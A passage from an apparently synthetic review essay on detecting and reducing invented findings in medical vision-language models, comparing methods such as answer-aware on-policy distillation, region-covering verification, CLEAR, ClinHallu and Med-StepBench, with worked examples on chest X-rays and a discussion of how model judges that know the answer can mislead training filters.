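gap = Σ p_student(w) × log[p_student(w) / p_teacher(w)],

where the sum covers every possible next token w. This technique is called on-policy distillation. The student practises on text like the text it will write in use, including its own mistakes, instead of copying a finished trace.

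The teacher's prompt includes the correct answer, which Qian and colleagues call an answer-aware hint. They intend it to direct the teacher to the evidence for the diagnosis. The teacher never writes a trace, but its probabilities depend on the answer, and the student has to match them without seeing the answer.

To find the words that depend on visual detail, Qian and colleagues shrink the image to a tenth of its resolution and enlarge it again, which blurs fine structures. They then compare the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote:

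evidence score = max(0, log p_teacher(token | sharp image) − log p_teacher(token | blurred image)).

If the teacher gives the word "left" a probability of 0.6 with the sharp image and 0.2 with the blurred one, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives "bronchograms" a probability of 0.8 with both, because the known diagnosis of pneumonia already makes the word likely, the score is 0.

Training averages the gap separately over the tokens with the highest scores and over the rest, then combines the two averages. If a 100-token reply has 10 tokens in the high-scoring group and the two groups have equal weight, each of those 10 tokens counts nine times as much as each of the other 90. The student also writes eight replies to each question, and replies with higher average scores get more weight.

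In the pneumonia example, this would reduce the influence of air bronchograms that the teacher predicts from the diagnosis alone. Some influence would remain, because the student still learns to match the teacher on low-scoring tokens. High-scoring tokens can also be wrong, since a teacher that misidentifies a skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung is still responding to visual detail.

On 1,200 questions about CT, MRI, diagnosis and lesion severity, a two-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 65.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 67.8% after standard on-policy distillation and 70.6% with the extra weighting, which is 34 more correct answers than with standard distillation. According to the published formula, the teacher had the answer in the standard version too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hint. Qian and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it's unknown whether the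 student invented fewer findings.

### Covering the evidence for a statement

Checking finished text requires connecting each statement to part of the image. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, extract the positive findings from a model's output and have another model draw a box around the region each one refers to. They then black out the box and run the original model again. They infer that the finding depends on that region if it disappears from the new output, and that it came from the model's learned language patterns if it remains.

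Combining this result with a judgement of whether the statement is true gives four classes. Suppose an X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe and an enlarged heart, but no nodules or air bronchograms.

| Class | Statement in the model's output | True? | After its region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | "Consolidation in the right lower lobe" | Yes | Disappears |
| Q2 | "A nodule in the left upper lobe" (really the end of a rib) | No | Disappears |
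| Q3 | "Air bronchograms in the right lower lobe" | No | Remains |
| Q4 | "The heart is enlarged" | Yes | Remains |

Zhou and colleagues accept only the first statement and count the other three as hallucinations. The nodule and the air bronchograms are both invented, but the model reported the nodule because it misread something in the image, and added the air bronchograms because they are a typical sign. Separating these errors is useful because correcting misreadings requires better vision, while filling in typical signs could come from the training text.

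The test shows that the model would mention the enlarged heart without seeing it, but the model may still have based its diagnosis on that statement. The consolidation passes the test even if it had no influence on the diagnosis.

The method has trouble with findings that have no clear location. If the box-drawing model can't find any air bronchograms, there is nothing to cover. If it draws a box anyway, the result depends on where the box happens to fall. A black patch can also mislead the vision-language model, as with MedGemma's reports of pneumothorax in the CheXthought test.

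Zhou and colleagues tested their detection method on four models and four datasets. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that the method ranks a hallucinated output above a sound one, so 50% is chance. Scores ranged from 65.6% to 77.0% for answers to questions and from 49.7% to 64.6% for chest X-ray reports. The method beat the best rival by about 3 points on average, but it is too weak to rely on for reports.

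Most of the benefit seems to come from judging whether a statement is true, but Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they make that judgement. On reports from MIMIC-CXR, detection had an F1 score of 0.506 with neither test, 0.546 with the covering test alone, 0.599 with the truth judgement alone and 0.611 with both. Their formula for correcting answers also depends only on truth, because it reverses yes-or-no answers in classes Q2 and Q3, which together contain all the false statements and no true ones. Accuracy rose by 13 points on average, but we can't tell what the covering test contributed.

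Correcting reports usually reduced hallucinations. For an eight-billion-parameter InternVL model on MIMIC-CXR, one measure of hallucinated findings fell from 49.1% to 38.7%. However, on another dataset, the share of sentences with hallucinations in Lingshu's reports rose from 1.9% to 10.8%.

### Normal and negative statements

Counter-Evidence Verification examines only positive findings, so it can't catch a false "no pleural effusion". Most of the same researchers later extended it in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a visually irrelevant hallucination as a statement that the image contradicts or doesn't support. This covers invented findings and false reassurance, but not findings that the model leaves out.

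The CLEAR method splits the output into short phrases, blurs the image region for each phrase and runs the model again. If it can't find a region, it blurs the whole image. It then measures how closely the new output repeats the phrase and whether details such as a negation have changed. A separate model scores how well the phrase matches the image before and after blurring, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.36, for example, is a relative drop of 40%. A small statistical model combines these measurements into a risk between 0 and 1, so a phrase isn't automatically treated as a hallucination because the model repeats it after blurring.

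In one example, the model wrote "There is no evidence of a pleural effusion", but the original report described small effusions on both sides. CLEAR gave the model's phrase a risk of 0.77. It gave a risk of 0.13 to a correct statement that the ribs and collarbones were intact.

Across four models and four datasets, ROC-AUC ranged from 68.4% to 79.8%, and CLEAR had the highest value in 14 of the 16 combinations. These figures look better than those for Counter-Evidence Verification, but the labels differ. Two language models compared each output with a reference answer, and Zou and colleagues kept only the labels on which both agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest phrases. In another published example, phrases that match the printed reference report word for word are labelled "hallucination", which suggests a wrong label or a printing mistake.

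A smaller test avoids much of this uncertainty. The researchers took 100 true phrases and made a small change to each, such as switching the side, reversing a negation or naming a different disease. Two clinicians reviewed all 200 phrases and labels. CLEAR reached a ROC-AUC of 80.1% on phrases from reports and 82.1% on those from question answering.

CLEAR still has difficulty with normal and negative phrases, which accounted for 79.6% of its false alarms and 87.4% of the hallucinations it missed, though Zou and colleagues don't report how common such phrases were overall. This difficulty is to be expected, because a model can still write "no pleural effusion" when a blur hides the base of a lung, whether or not it used that region of the original image. The test may therefore fail to distinguish a true statement from a false one.

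### Errors of seeing, recall and reasoning

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasoning with a reference trace at three stages, in which the model describes the image, recalls relevant medical knowledge, and combines the two to reach an answer. Researchers can then trace a wrong answer to the stage where the error began.

In one case, an X-ray showed a hip injury that a teenage boy had suffered during a track competition, and the question was which muscle had caused it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a fracture at the neck of the thigh bone and chose a muscle of the buttock. The researchers replaced its medical knowledge with the reference version, which lists where each muscle attaches, but it still chose the same muscle. When they also replaced its description of the image with one that placed a bone fragment at the front of the pelvis, it correctly chose a muscle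 of the thigh.

The benchmark has 7,031 questions from four existing datasets. Visual errors were the most common overall. On VQA-RAD, 42.9% of the descriptions by 11 models contained at least one error, compared with 13.7% of the knowledge stages. On the harder MedXpertQA, 43.1% of the knowledge stages contained an error. Giving the models the reference description raised accuracy by 15.5 points on VQA-RAD and 13.8 on MedXpertQA, while giving them the reference knowledge raised it by 4.6 and 33.4. The models therefore use the written evidence, at least when someone else supplies it. But the researchers selected reference traces that support the correct answer, so the reference descriptions and knowledge may also reveal that answer.

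How these traces were made matters to the case against synthetic data. Qwen3.5-Plus, the teacher, wrote them from the image and the question, without the answer. It was prompted to describe the image without making a diagnosis or referring to the question, and to be honest about uncertainty. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, then checked each trace against the correct answer and discarded those that had missing stages or didn't support that answer.

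Yang and colleagues used the same procedure to make 11,408 training traces and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on different parts of them. The table shows accuracy and the share of image descriptions with an error, both in percent.

| Training | VQA-RAD accuracy | VQA-RAD errors of seeing | PathVQA accuracy | PathVQA errors of seeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 32.3 | 72.7 | 34.7 |
| Answers only | 82.8 | 28.2 | 73.6 | 32.8 |
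| Image descriptions | 82.2 | 22.8 | 77.1 | 30.2 |
| Medical knowledge | 81.9 | 31.5 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Full traces | 83.7 | 22.6 | 78.8 | 27.6 |

Training on full traces lowered perception errors by 9.7 points on VQA-RAD and 7.1 on PathVQA. Training on answers alone lowered them by less, and the traces accounted for more than 5 points of the reduction on each dataset. Recall errors also fell, from 6.2% to 4.2% on VQA-RAD and from 14.2% to 7.8% on PathVQA. Training on medical knowledge without image descriptions greatly increased perception errors on PathVQA, so the content of the traces matters as well as their source.

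This is good evidence against rejecting all model-written traces. It is weaker evidence that the student learned to read images better, because the same teacher wrote both the traces used to train the student and the references the judge used to assess the student's descriptions. A student that copied the teacher's habits, including its mistakes, could appear more accurate. The filter also checked whether traces agreed with the answer, but not whether each visual statement was true.

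In the CheXthought experiment, training on GPT-5.2's traces made the student model worse. GPT-5.2 apparently wrote the traces without seeing the correct answers, and the student may have got worse because the team kept traces with wrong diagnoses. But the models, images and tests also differed, so this comparison can't show that filtering caused the difference in results.

### When an explanation misleads the judge

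Yang and colleagues' judge was fairly reliable. Two people with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the benchmark, and on the image descriptions they agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time and with each other 93.2% of the time. But the judge had a reference description to compare with. Checking a new trace is harder because the model has to compare the text directly with the image.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Med-StepBench*, tested this with cancer scans that combine CT with PET, which shows how actively tissue takes up a tracer. They made false statements by changing an organ, finding, measurement or diagnosis in ones that clinicians had verified. Models had to decide whether each statement matched the scan. In one experiment, the researchers added an explanation written by a language model or a clinician.

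The table shows the percentage of false statements that each model caught.

| Judge | No explanation | Language model's explanation | Clinician's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 98 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 96 | 70 |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90 | 86 | 72 |
| Med-Flamingo | 84 | 24 | 76 |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60 | 57 | 58 |

Four of the five models accepted many more false statements when given a clinician's explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that text in the style of a real report is more persuasive. Explanations from a language model had little effect on most of the models, but Med-Flamingo missed three quarters of the false statements when given them.

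The high figures in the first column don't show that the models could tell true statements from false ones, because only about half of the statements they flagged were false. If half the statements were false, as in the benchmark's last two stages, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have flagged about 96% of the true ones as well. A clinician's explanation made it flag fewer statements, but no more accurately. It flagged 74% of the false statements, and 47% of its flags were correct, so on the same assumption it must have flagged about 83% of the true ones.

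Other results support this reading. Without extra information, the best models had F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.73 on descriptions of lesions and on diagnoses, where a judge that flagged every statement would score 0.67. The benchmark tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so newer models may do better.

### Judges that know the answer

Several training pipelines rely on a model to review traces, as *MedXIAOHE* does for its six quality checks. A trace is an explanation, often in a clinician's style, so it may persuade that model even when it describes findings that aren't in the image. Knowing the correct answer could make this worse. If the model can't see whether air bronchograms are present but knows that the patient has pneumonia, the sign will seem plausible.

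Nguyen and colleagues' judges didn't know the correct answer, so this is an inference. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer from their judge in a text-only medical setting, it found a much smaller rise in errors in steps that weighed diagnoses. Knowing the answer can therefore distort a judge's labels, although in that case it seems to have made the judge stricter.

A filter can make a training set worse. Suppose a teacher model can't detect air bronchograms and mentions them in 80 of 100 pneumonias, whether or not they are visible. It will be right in 24 cases and wrong in 56. A judge with the error rates just estimated for Gemini 2.5 Flash would reject about 41 of the false mentions and 20 of the true ones. That leaves 15 false mentions and 4 true ones, so the share of mentions that are false rises from 70% to 79%.

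A safer check would give the judge the image and one stated finding, without the diagnosis or the rest of the trace. Marking the relevant region could also help, as boxes did for the models that Wu, Yang and colleagues tested. A judge can separately check from the text whether the trace supports the correct diagnosis. Developers would still need to compare the judge with radiologists for each type of finding, because hiding the diagnosis doesn't help a model recognize signs it otherwise can't.

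### Which faults each method can catch

| Method | Invented findings | Unused findings | Test on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViCoR | Doesn't check statements | Favours examples whose answers need the image, but doesn't test individual findings | No separate test |
| Hard negatives | Doesn't check statements | Rewards answers that change with the image, but doesn't test individual findings | None, since the model writes no traces |
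| Med-OPD | Gives less weight to words the teacher expects without visual detail | Not tested | The teacher knows the answer, but there is no comparison without it |
| Counter-Evidence Verification | Yes, if its judgement of truth is right | No, it tests whether a statement depends on the image | None, only model outputs |
| CLEAR | Yes, including false normal statements, with many errors | No, for the same reason | None, only model outputs |
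| ClinHallu | Yes, by comparison with a reference trace | Partly, by replacing whole stages and checking the answer | None, its own traces are answer-blind |

Singh and colleagues tested a filter on answer-conditioned traces, but it removed only the phrase "ground truth is X" and its variants, so it couldn't detect an invented symptom or sign.

With a small change, Counter-Evidence Verification could also test for unused findings. It already reruns the model after covering each region, so it could record whether the final diagnosis changes, as Xiong and colleagues did with edited X-rays. This would distinguish findings the model used from those it detected but did not use.

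Developers could also apply the covering test to the teacher before any student trains on its traces. They would cover the region where the teacher reported air bronchograms and ask again, leaving the diagnosis in the prompt. If the teacher still reports the sign, the finding probably came from the diagnosis. If the test worked perfectly, filtering this way would remove all 56 false mentions by the teacher in the last example, but also the 24 true ones, because that teacher can't detect the sign even when it is there.
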